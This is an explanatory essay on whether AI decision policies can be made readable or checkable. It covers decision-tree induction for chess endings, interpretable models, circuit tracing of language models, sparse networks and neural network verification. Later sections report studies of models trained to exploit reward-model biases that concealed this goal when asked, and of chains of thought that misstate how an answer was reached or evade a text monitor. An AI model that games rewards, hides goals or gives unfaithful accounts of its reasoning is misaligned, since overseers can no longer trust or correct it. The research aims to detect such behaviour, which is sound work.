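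Ross Quinlan's program ID3 built the tree from examples that someone had already classified. ID3 chooses the question that most reduces the uncertainty about an example's class, divides the examples by their answers, and repeats this within each group. Suppose 50 of 100 positions are lost, and a question divides them into two groups of 50, one with 45 lost positions and the other with 5. The uncertainty about whether each position is lost falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits.

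Shapiro (1983) reports in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* that Quinlan's learned programs ran five times as fast as the best ones people had written, but that earlier work of this kind had tended to produce rules users could not understand. People can follow a decision tree step by step, but if the order of its questions reflects only what separates the examples fastest, the steps may not match any reasoning a chess player would recognise.

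Shapiro's remedy was to have a chess expert break the main question into smaller ones and supply examples for each. ID3 then learned a small tree for every question, and the answer from one tree became a test in the tree above it. King and pawn against king had five smaller problems, including whether the pawn can run to the far side of the board without being caught. A harder ending, in which a pawn one step from promotion faces a rook, had nine trees on four levels. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied the examples.

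The finished rules were fully correct, and they answered questions that players of international master standard find difficult. ID3 could also find fully correct trees without the expert's divisions, so the main benefit of the divisions was to make the result understandable to people. This may be the best early evidence that the window exists for a problem people find hard.

The people who chose the concepts will find Shapiro's rules easier to read than a stranger would, so they are not the ideal readers for a test. The rules also fall short of a full policy because they decide only whether White can win from a position. A player who always moved to some winning position could still never finish the game, as sometimes happened with the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues.

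### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Shapiro mentions a similar success outside chess. Ryszard Michalski's program used examples to learn rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. Specialists could check these rules in their heads, and the rules were more accurate than ones engineers had drawn up by interviewing experts.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the most influential recent version of this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that making a model interpretable often doesn't make it less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age or number of previous offences, simple models often do as well as complicated ones if the data is prepared carefully.

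One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A list of three rules was about as accurate on records from a county in Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

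Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr gave a reason to expect such results in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022). Many problems have a large set of different models that are nearly as good as the best one, called the Rashomon set. The larger this set, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a fraction r of all the models under consideration are nearly as good as the best, and a smaller family of N simple models resembles a random sample of them. The chance that at least one simple model is nearly as good as the best is

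1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

If r is 1% and there are 300 simple models, the chance is 95%. If r is one in a million, it is 0.03%. The chance therefore depends heavily on how common good models are, which is usually difficult to measure directly. Semenova and colleagues suggest that if several very different learning methods reach similar accuracy on the same data, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for.

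Rudin acknowledges that finding a good simple model can take a lot of computing and expert work. Her argument is therefore compatible with most simple models being poor, or with a low-effort search failing to find a good one.

The argument applies less clearly to policies. Nobody can predict a future arrest with much accuracy, so a complicated model has little extra detail to exploit. By contrast, a policy table has a definite action in every state, and a simplified copy loses fidelity wherever it leaves out a detail that matters. The copy may still perform well. One folded version of the ACAS Xu table changed the best advisory in 6% of states but had fewer near-collisions than the original.

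Another problem is that membership of the Rashomon set depends on average performance, which can hide a failure in a rare and dangerous state, so the simplest policy in the set may have a serious fault. But a reviewer is much more likely to notice the fault in a few rules than in a network.

### Short descriptions and understanding

Some thinkers believe that understanding something means finding a short description of it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put it as "comprehension is compression". A scientific theory is useful because it is much shorter than the observations it explains, and a theory as long as its data would explain nothing. Shapiro's work fits this idea well, because when the examples cover every possible case, the learned rules are a compact replacement for the facts.

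On this view, finding a small policy and finding a readable one are partly the same task. Schoppers used variables to write a single rule that covers every block, which made the plan both shorter and easier to understand.

Perfect chess is a strong counterexample to the simple version of this view. Michie estimated that the shortest program that plays it would take about 10⁴ bits, a little over one kilobyte, while Van Emden and Vellino allow about 10⁴ bytes. A table with ten bytes for each of the estimated 10⁵⁰ legal positions would need 10⁵¹ bytes. Yet a person who has read and understood the whole program still does not know the best opening move. The program is short because it leaves all the computation until it is run, and nobody could run it to the end.

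Michie's requirement that a person should be able to carry out the policy solves this problem. A description helps a reader if it is short and the reader can use it to work out an action in reasonable time. The language of the description also matters. A neural network is a short description of a policy, but it is written in weights and sums, and almost nobody thinks in those terms.

### Tasks that may have no window

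Michie thought the job of machine intelligence was to find out whether a given task has a window and, if it does, to build the program inside it. His later work concerned tasks that might not have one. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call these "ultra-complex domains", meaning problems too complicated for experts to form effective concepts without help.

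They used two chess endings as test cases. John Roycroft, whom they describe as the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the first, king and two bishops against king and knight, and then took a test. He achieved only partial mastery. The second, king and two bishops against king and queen, has about a hundred million positions. They asked thirteen grandmasters to divide one of its longest winning lines into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked them to keep the comments private.

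The researchers thought the grandmasters were awed by the difficulty, but some may have been busy, so Roycroft's result is the better evidence. He was only one expert, though, and another person or more study time might have produced a different result.

They proposed that the computer invent the concepts and teach them to people. Stephen Muggleton's programs DUCE and CIGOL began to automate the step of dividing a problem into smaller ones, which Shapiro had needed a chess expert to do. If this worked, a small, readable policy might exist even where nobody had been able to find one unaided.

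By the following year, Michie's doubts had become more general. In an address, Michie (1989) discussed the limits of people's ability to build theories and understand solutions. He also raised the possibility that machine strategies cannot always be explained, and extended the discussion from chess to predicting the structure of proteins.

The full game of chess is much harder than any ending. Shapiro cites an estimate that a grandmaster knows about 50,000 patterns. The largest collections that engineers had built by interviewing experts did not much exceed 2,000 rules, and one working rule per day counted as adequate progress. At that speed, writing 50,000 rules would take 137 years. Learning rules from examples could shorten the writing, but reviewing them at one minute each would still take more than 800 hours. These figures are only a rough guide because one pattern does not always correspond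 to one rule.

Grandmasters can carry out a strong chess policy, but they can't necessarily explain it. Michie and Hayes-Michie argue that the more complex a skill is, the more of it is intuitive and inaccessible even to the expert. Driving is probably similar. Most adults can make the left turn, but few could write down how they judge whether the other driver will yield. So a task can be within human ability even if no one has managed to state a readable policy for it.

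Perception is a further difficulty in driving. "If a pedestrian is on the crossing, brake" is a readable rule, but a car has to recognise the pedestrian in a camera image, and a rule that works from millions of pixels is much harder to write. Rudin's claim about simple models mainly concerns inputs that are already meaningful. It may therefore be possible to make the decision part of a driving policy both small and readable, but not the perception part.

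For conversation, even a lookup table is infeasible. Van Emden and Vellino consider a program that looks up its replies to inputs of 50 words from a vocabulary of 1,024, which gives 2⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs. They divide this number by four to allow for the predictability of language, but that correction is too small. If three quarters of a text is redundant, 500 bits shrink to 125, which leaves about 4 × 10³⁷ inputs. That table would still be too large to store, and nobody has found a short set of rules that produces good conversation.

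### Evidence for and against a window

One good example is enough to show that a task has a window. The example must be a readable policy, with its size stated, that performs as well as the best unreadable one. Readers who had no part in writing it would take the prediction test and the fault test, and would also try to carry it out by hand. Trying it by hand would rule out a policy that is short but needs too much calculation, such as the program for perfect chess.

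Michie's later project suggests a different experiment, in which people would learn concepts invented by a computer and then try to master an ending that had defeated Roycroft. If they succeeded, that would show that the ending had a policy both small and readable all along.

Proving that a task has no window is harder, because somebody may always find a better description. For a small problem, a computer can sometimes search every decision tree up to a given size. If none performs well, that rules out trees up to that size that use the same questions, but better questions could change the result, as the 428-row table illustrates. The questions also have to be readable. A ten-question tree doesn't help a reviewer if one of the questions is whether a neural network detects a hazard.

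For large problems, the best available evidence against a small, readable policy that performs as well as a neural network is a persistent performance gap. If several teams try hard to write or learn readable policies for a task, with different vocabularies and increasingly large size limits, and all of their policies still perform much worse than a network, such a policy is unlikely, though still possible. If the gap shrinks each time someone finds better concepts, the earlier failures were probably due to the vocabulary.

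## The view that a compact network can be given a larger readable account

If the best known policy for a task is a neural network, engineers could keep the network and produce a separate account of it for people to read. Software already works this way, since programmers review source code while the computer runs machine code that almost nobody reads. The account can be much larger than the network because it doesn't have to fit on the computer in a car or aircraft.

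The comparison with software has a weak point, because programmers write source code before compiling it, while researchers have to work out the account of a network after it has been trained. That account may describe something the network doesn't do, leave out something it does, or be too long to read.

### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

Because of superposition, a single neuron often has no single meaning. To separate the features, researchers train a small extra network, called a sparse autoencoder, on a layer's activity. It learns a dictionary of many more directions than the layer has neurons, and represents the layer's activity on each input as a sum of a few of them.

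Researchers first record the layer's activity, h, on a large number of inputs. The autoencoder's encoder turns h into a strength for every dictionary entry, and its decoder tries to rebuild h from those strengths:

f = ReLU(Eh + b), h′ = Df + c.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

|h − h′|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes every active entry, so most strengths stay at zero, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each column of D is one entry's direction. Training keeps each direction at length 1, because otherwise it could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. A person then looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and gives the entry a label, such as "parked van".

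The pentagon of five driving features in two units shows the effect of the penalty. When an ambulance and a closed lane appeared together, the two stored numbers were the same as for a cyclist at strength 0.62. An autoencoder with the five arrows as its dictionary could rebuild those numbers perfectly from either the pair or the cyclist, but the penalty would be 2λ for the pair and only 0.62λ for the cyclist, so it would report a cyclist. That report would be wrong about the road but a fair description of the network, whose own readout also gave the cyclist the highest value.

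The readable account is usually larger than the network it describes. A dictionary of 1,000 features for a single 50-neuron layer in one of the small ACAS Xu networks would need about 100,000 weights, more than seven times as many as the whole network has.

### Replacing part of a model with its dictionary

Language models are transformers, networks that alternate between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and MLP layers, which process the information held at each word. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a dictionary, called a cross-layer transcoder, that can stand in for the MLP layers. It reads the model's internal numbers at one layer and predicts what the MLP layers from there on will produce. They call the model with the transcoder in place of its MLP layers a replacement model.

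They did this for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

| Model | Features in the largest dictionary | Features active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | about 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Reading the labels of 30 million features at ten seconds each would take nine and a half years without a break, so people can use such a dictionary only to look up individual features.

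The replacement for the 18-layer model had a fidelity of 50%, meaning that it chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The network that imitated the ACAS Xu table had a fidelity of 98%, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a language model chooses among thousands of tokens and the aircraft system chooses among five advisories. The test also left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, someone who reviewed the replacement model could not assume that the original behaves the same way.

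### Tracing a single answer

To explain the original model's answer to a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model for that prompt. They keep the original's attention patterns and, wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, add the difference back as an "error node". The corrected model gives exactly the original's output, but only because of these corrections.

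They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the words of the prompt, the error nodes and the possible next tokens. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection. The arrows entering a feature add up to its total input, which has to pass a threshold before the feature becomes active.

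*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to "Austin". To test this path, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

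A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. For one acronym-completion prompt, they measured completeness, roughly the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features still in the graph.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A reader of the smallest graph therefore misses about two fifths of what matters for a single token. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At three hours each, reviewing 1,000 decisions would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

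An attribution graph also explains only what happened in one state. For the left turn, it might show why the car waited, but not what the car would have done if the oncoming driver had slowed down.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

A well-known finding from circuit tracing concerns a plan. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. Its second line ended with "a starving rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, the researchers expected it to write most of the line before finding a rhyme.

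The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break before the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit" there, before the model had written any of the line. In the graph for "like", an earlier word in the line, the same rabbit features promoted features for comparisons, which suggests that the choice of ending influenced the words leading up to it.

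The researchers then changed the features at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. Changing the same features at any other position had no effect on the final word. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new ending word at the line break worked 70% of the time.

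This is good evidence that a readable account can reveal a plan that is not explicit in the network's output. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say the model may not always plan, or their dictionary may lack the features for some words.

### Looking for the same plan in open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the whole experiment, because neither the model nor its dictionary is public. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software, released in May 2025, that draws attribution graphs for models with public weights. Other groups have since looked for planning in those models.

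In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular word later and to prepare the text for that word. This is a stricter standard than finding the future word somewhere inside the model. They began with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model needs "an" before "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, only the largest reliably chose "an". Strengthening the "accountant" features in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights made "an" much more likely, so these models seem to have a weaker version of the mechanism.

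Couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme early, but seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes, small models that predict the rhyming word from the network's internal numbers, and found clear information about the rhyme at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested. Probes can find information that a network never uses, so this is weaker evidence than changing the numbers and observing the output.

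*What's the plan?* (2026) is more optimistic and reports evidence of planning in 23 open models, the smallest with 1 billion weights.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, is more sceptical about small models. Jacopin combined four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights with six public dictionaries and repeated the experiment, suppressing one rhyme and adding another at each position. The change took effect at or next to the last token before the rhyme, and it was large enough to alter the text in only two of seven combinations. When Jacopin added a word at the line break, the models put it at the start of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same.

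Jacopin's dictionaries might have lacked the features that hold a plan, so the last test did not use them. It replaced everything the model stored at the line break with what it stored there for a similar poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin says this limits how far the original finding extends but does not claim to have refuted it, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger than these models.

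### Where the account departs from the network

Two systems can produce the same output by different methods, so a replacement model may match the original on the inputs researchers have tried and still differ from it on new ones. The only way to check is to change something inside the original model and see whether the replacement predicted the result.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum at about 92, another computes that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as though it had added two numbers ending in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The account correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but did not reliably predict the new digit.

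Their broader measurements also gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. When they altered the replacement model and the original in the same way, the two still changed in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew with every further layer. A larger account isn't necessarily more faithful, since larger dictionaries reconstructed the model's activity better but predicted the size of the changes worse.

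A clearer account may also be less faithful. On a prompt about countries and their capitals, a dictionary trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer, which is much easier to read. But if the original model does pass the information through a series of features that reinforce one another, the merged version omits this.

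Other parts of the computation are missing. The method takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because the correct option had a "B" next to it, but did not show how the model determined that the option was correct. In the graph for a deliberately garbled request, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace why the model refused. This is a serious weakness for a reviewer, because hidden faults are most likely on unusual inputs.

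Labels can mislead as well. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a general feature for saying "during" by testing twelve prompts that the model completes with that word, but no single feature was active on all twelve. They also admit to mislabelling several addition features when they relied on example texts alone. They found the mistakes by plotting every feature's response to all the sums of two numbers below 100, of which there are only 10,000. Reviewers could do the same for a policy with a few inputs, as engineers already do with maps of aircraft encounters, but not for one that receives free text or camera images.

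### Networks trained to be easier to trace

Researchers can train a network whose internal structure is easier to follow, instead of explaining an ordinary one afterwards. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code, as described in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

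They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should close with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest network circuit that could do it, replacing every other part of the model with its average activity. At the same overall performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in dense ones. Removing just the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on it.

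The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. An attention step in a later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. The researchers expected a very long list to dilute the average, and stray opening brackets earlier in the program to raise it. When they tested both situations, the model made the mistakes they had predicted. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

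This is perhaps the closest language-model research has come to meeting both parts of the definition of legibility, because people read an account of a network, predicted its behaviour and found a fault. But the readers were the researchers who had trained the model. They chose three tasks that looked simple and spent about a day on each circuit. The parts of the bracket circuit also had 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers doubt they could have traced the circuit without knowing which task to look for.

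Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. When the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

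Storage isn't the main problem. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits for its position and 32 bits for its value.

To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate the internal numbers of each into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, then translated that change and applied it to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close with the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. With this arrangement, the efficient dense model can stay in use while reviewers examine the sparse one. The researchers call the results preliminary and propose using bridges on narrow but important subjects, such as deception.

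*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could make sense of a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models one at a time, far more than in the dense models used for comparison.

### Words a model is ready to say

A much shorter account is a list of words that the model is ready to say but hasn't said. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to produce such lists in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the model's internal numbers at one layer affects the words it would produce now or later. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix for each layer:

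J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(t), for all positions t′ from t onwards.

Here h(t) is the model's list of numbers at word t in that layer, and h(final, t′) is the list in the last layer at the same word or a later one. Multiplying h(t) by J, and then by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words are the readable account.

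When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In other cases, the words showed that the model had noticed a bug in a program or had recognised that search results contained hidden instructions. Of two models trained to misbehave, one gave words such as "secretly" and "trick", and the other gave words such as "reward" and "bias". Someone who didn't know what these models had been trained to do might have found the words less telling.

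These words also seem to matter to the model's reasoning. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the representations behind them, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the new representations mostly undid the improvement.

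The account is incomplete by design and leaves out most of what the model represents. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and in the first third of the layers its lists are mostly noise. It is better suited to flagging things for reviewers to investigate than to showing that nothing is wrong.

### Reasoning written out before an answer

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. This text is a partial plan in ordinary language, written as the model decides. For the left turn, it might read "the oncoming car is slowing, so I can go". A reviewer can read it without tracing a circuit, but can't use it to approve the policy in advance because it covers only the branch the model is about to take.

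The model reads its own text as it continues, so the steps it writes can affect the answer, but they aren't necessarily the real reasons for it. After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method people learn at school, but Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had used two parallel paths instead. They think it learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, while training gave it a separate way to do them.

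Anthropic gives further examples. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's written steps matched its internal features, which included one for the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to steps that would lead to it. The text is easy to read in all of these cases, so readability alone is not evidence that an account is faithful.

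A longer text isn't necessarily a better guide, since a model can make up several steps as easily as one. Length should help most when a problem needs more steps than the network can carry out in one forward pass, because some of the work then has to appear in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku could name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas by identifying Texas internally, without writing "Texas". A developer who rewards brevity to save computing time may therefore remove steps that the model can do internally but that a reader would want to see.

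Hanna and Ameisen also warn that a model that can plan without writing the plan down could pursue a goal that someone monitoring its text would miss. Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit biases in the models that score its answers. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found features representing the goal inside the network. Reviewers can therefore use circuit tracing to check written reasoning against what the network does. Each graph takes hours to understand, so they could check only a small sample of answers this way.

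## The view that a policy can be checked without being read

Reviewers usually want to understand a policy only to answer questions about it, such as whether the car it controls ever turns left while a pedestrian is on the crossing. If a program can prove that the car never does, a reviewer has to read the question and trust the proof, but doesn't have to read the policy.

Checking a policy by computer could save a great deal of reading. The definition of a near mid-air collision fits on one line, while the 45 ACAS Xu networks have almost 600,000 weights. The approach only works if the computer can finish the check in reasonable time, which depends partly on the policy's format.

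### Formats that make some questions easy

*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen formats for logical formulas by their size and by the questions a computer can answer quickly in each, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's size.

Suppose a formula over 30 yes/no variables is true in exactly the states where a car brakes, which are those with a pedestrian on the crossing or a red light. A computer could count these states by adding the 2²⁹ with a pedestrian to the 2²⁹ with a red light, but it would count the states with both twice. If the formula is instead written as "a pedestrian, or no pedestrian and a red light", the two cases never overlap, and the total is 2²⁹ + 2²⁸, or about 805 million. With 20 overlapping rules, correcting for every combination could take about a million terms. Rewriting the rules so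 that none overlap avoids this, but it can make the formula far longer.

The table lists some of the formats from the most compact to the least.

| Format | Does the car ever brake? | In how many states? | Is this policy the same as another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any formula | Slow | Slow | Slow |
| Parts joined by "and" share no variables | Quick | Slow | Slow |
| Also, parts joined by "or" never overlap | Quick | Quick | Unknown |
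| Decision diagram with one fixed order of tests | Quick | Quick | Quick |
| Full list of the states where the car brakes | Quick | Quick | Quick |

"Slow" here assumes that P is not equal to NP. The last column matters after an update, when a reviewer who approved the old version may want to know whether the new one differs from it anywhere. If both diagrams use the same fixed order of tests, a computer can shrink each to its smallest form and check whether the two match.

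Moving up the table saves space but usually means that some questions can no longer be answered quickly. One exception is a plain list of alternative cases, which can be much longer than a formula of the second type without making any of these questions quicker to answer. Darwiche and Marquis therefore advise designers to list the questions they need answered and then choose the most compact format that answers them quickly.

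They do not require a readable format, and they point out that the most powerful formats are unsuitable for people to write or interpret directly. A policy can therefore be easy to check and still fail both tests of legibility.

### Why questions about networks are hard

A neural network can quickly compute what to do in one state, but establishing what it does across all states is much harder. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check.

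The reason is that a network can contain a logic puzzle like the one Jonsson and Bäckström used against universal plans. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a set of test networks built this way. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "A or B or not C", one unit can compute

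ReLU(C − A − B),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

However, the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and setting every variable to one half would satisfy every clause, so the network needs a second output to rule this out. For each variable x, two more hidden units can compute ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), which is zero if x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up these values for all the variables. Some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with 100 variables and 500 clauses needs only 700 hidden units.

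A tool that always answered such questions quickly would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which most researchers think is impossible. This result concerns the worst case, so a network trained to steer a car may be much easier to check than one built to encode a puzzle.

Fixing which hidden units are above zero reduces the network to a linear formula. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. To avoid checking them all, most of the best verification tools first calculate rough limits on the output and divide the problem only where these limits are too loose.

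For example, suppose the tool must prove that ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each term is at most 1, so the rough limit is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. If the tool splits the range at zero, one term is always zero in each half, so the limit falls to 1 and the proof is complete. A hard problem may need so many splits that the tool runs out of time.

### What current tools can handle

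The annual competition VNN-COMP compares these tools on standard hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, held in Lisbon. In the 2025 round, seven tools worked on 25 sets of problems, with networks of about 100 to 138 million weights. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample, an input that violates the property, in 1,082.

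We can infer little about large networks from these totals, because the main track included 1,080 problems about two text classifiers with only about 4,000 weights each. A network's size is also a poor guide to how much a proof covers. For the 138-million-weight network, which classifies images, each problem is to determine whether changing some pixels of one particular image can change its label. For another group of networks, with up to 7.4 million weights, the problems concern camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre.

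A reviewer of a policy usually has a much broader question, about every state the car could be in. Some of the competition's problems also require the tool to check a safety condition over the whole range of states, but the networks in those problems have between 1,000 and 4,000 weights and at most six inputs. The transformers in the competition's image-recognition problems have at most 76,000 weights, while the largest language models that Liu and colleagues examined have 70 billion.

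The tools also make mistakes. In the main track, three of the seven gave wrong answers or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. Most of these errors came from a tool that relies on sampling and can't prove anything. But when the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, five tools had errors. Some counterexamples violated the property on one computer but not another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. So a proof about the network's arithmetic may not hold exactly for the processor in the car.

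A reviewer can easily confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but confirming that none exists is harder unless the tool also produces a proof that another program can check. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal, so for now a reviewer often has to trust the tool.

### Proofs about whole sequences of decisions

Most VNN-COMP problems concern a single output, but a collision usually results from many decisions. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition for tools that verify neural networks controlling a moving system, such as a car or a drone. In one problem, a car follows another at a safe distance. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and suddenly slows down, and the tool has to prove that the gap stays large enough throughout the next five seconds. The controller has five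 layers of 20 neurons. CORA, one of the four tools, found a proof in about three seconds.

Of 23 cases from 12 problems, CORA proved the required property in 14, found a violation in 7, and could not settle 2. In one unsettled case, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit for 40 seconds while approaching another. Simulations looked stable, but CORA's estimate of where the spacecraft might be grew with every step until it was too broad for a proof.

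Another proof, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers only about 2.6% of the original combinations of starting conditions. CORA completed the proof only after its users cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its original width.

Several violations involved a simplified collision-avoidance system that tells a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, each with five layers of 20 neurons. Assuming the pilot always chose the worst permitted acceleration, CORA proved the aircraft safe for one of four starting climb rates and found near-collisions for the other three. As in Bak and Tran's search, a computer quickly found faults in small networks of this kind without anyone reading the weights.

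The training method can affect how long a policy takes to verify more than its size does. Two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle each have two layers of 64 neurons. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained on whole ranges of states at a time to make it less sensitive to small differences in its input. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Engineers can therefore make a policy easier to check without making it smaller or more readable.

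### Reasons that hold in many states

Verification can also help explain what a policy did. *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning* (Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux, 2023) defines an explanation as a set of facts about the starting state. In every state that shares those facts, the policy must choose the same sequence of actions. The explanation is minimal if dropping any one fact would break this guarantee.

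In their example, Yvette is driving to her holiday destination and has to use a toll road, but she has neither a pass nor cash. The policy sends her to a cash machine to withdraw money and then to the toll gate. The method starts with everything that is true at the outset and tries to remove one fact at a time. It is Friday, but the policy would choose the same actions on any other day, so the method removes that fact. It is also sunny. If it were raining, the policy would have her buy a pass online when she reached the cash machine, so the sunshine has to stay in the explanation. A reviewer who sees this would have good reason to ask why the weather affects how she pays.

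Such an explanation covers much more than an attribution graph, which describes a single state. If a state consists of 40 yes/no facts and the explanation depends on only 10 of them, the explanation covers 2³⁰ states, or about a billion, although many of them may be impossible.

To test whether a fact can be left out of an explanation, a solver has to prove that the network would still choose the same action at each step without it. An explanation needs at most one test per variable per step. Checking one step at a time was 5 to 10 times faster than giving the solver the whole sequence, but still took up to 2,176 tests per explanation.

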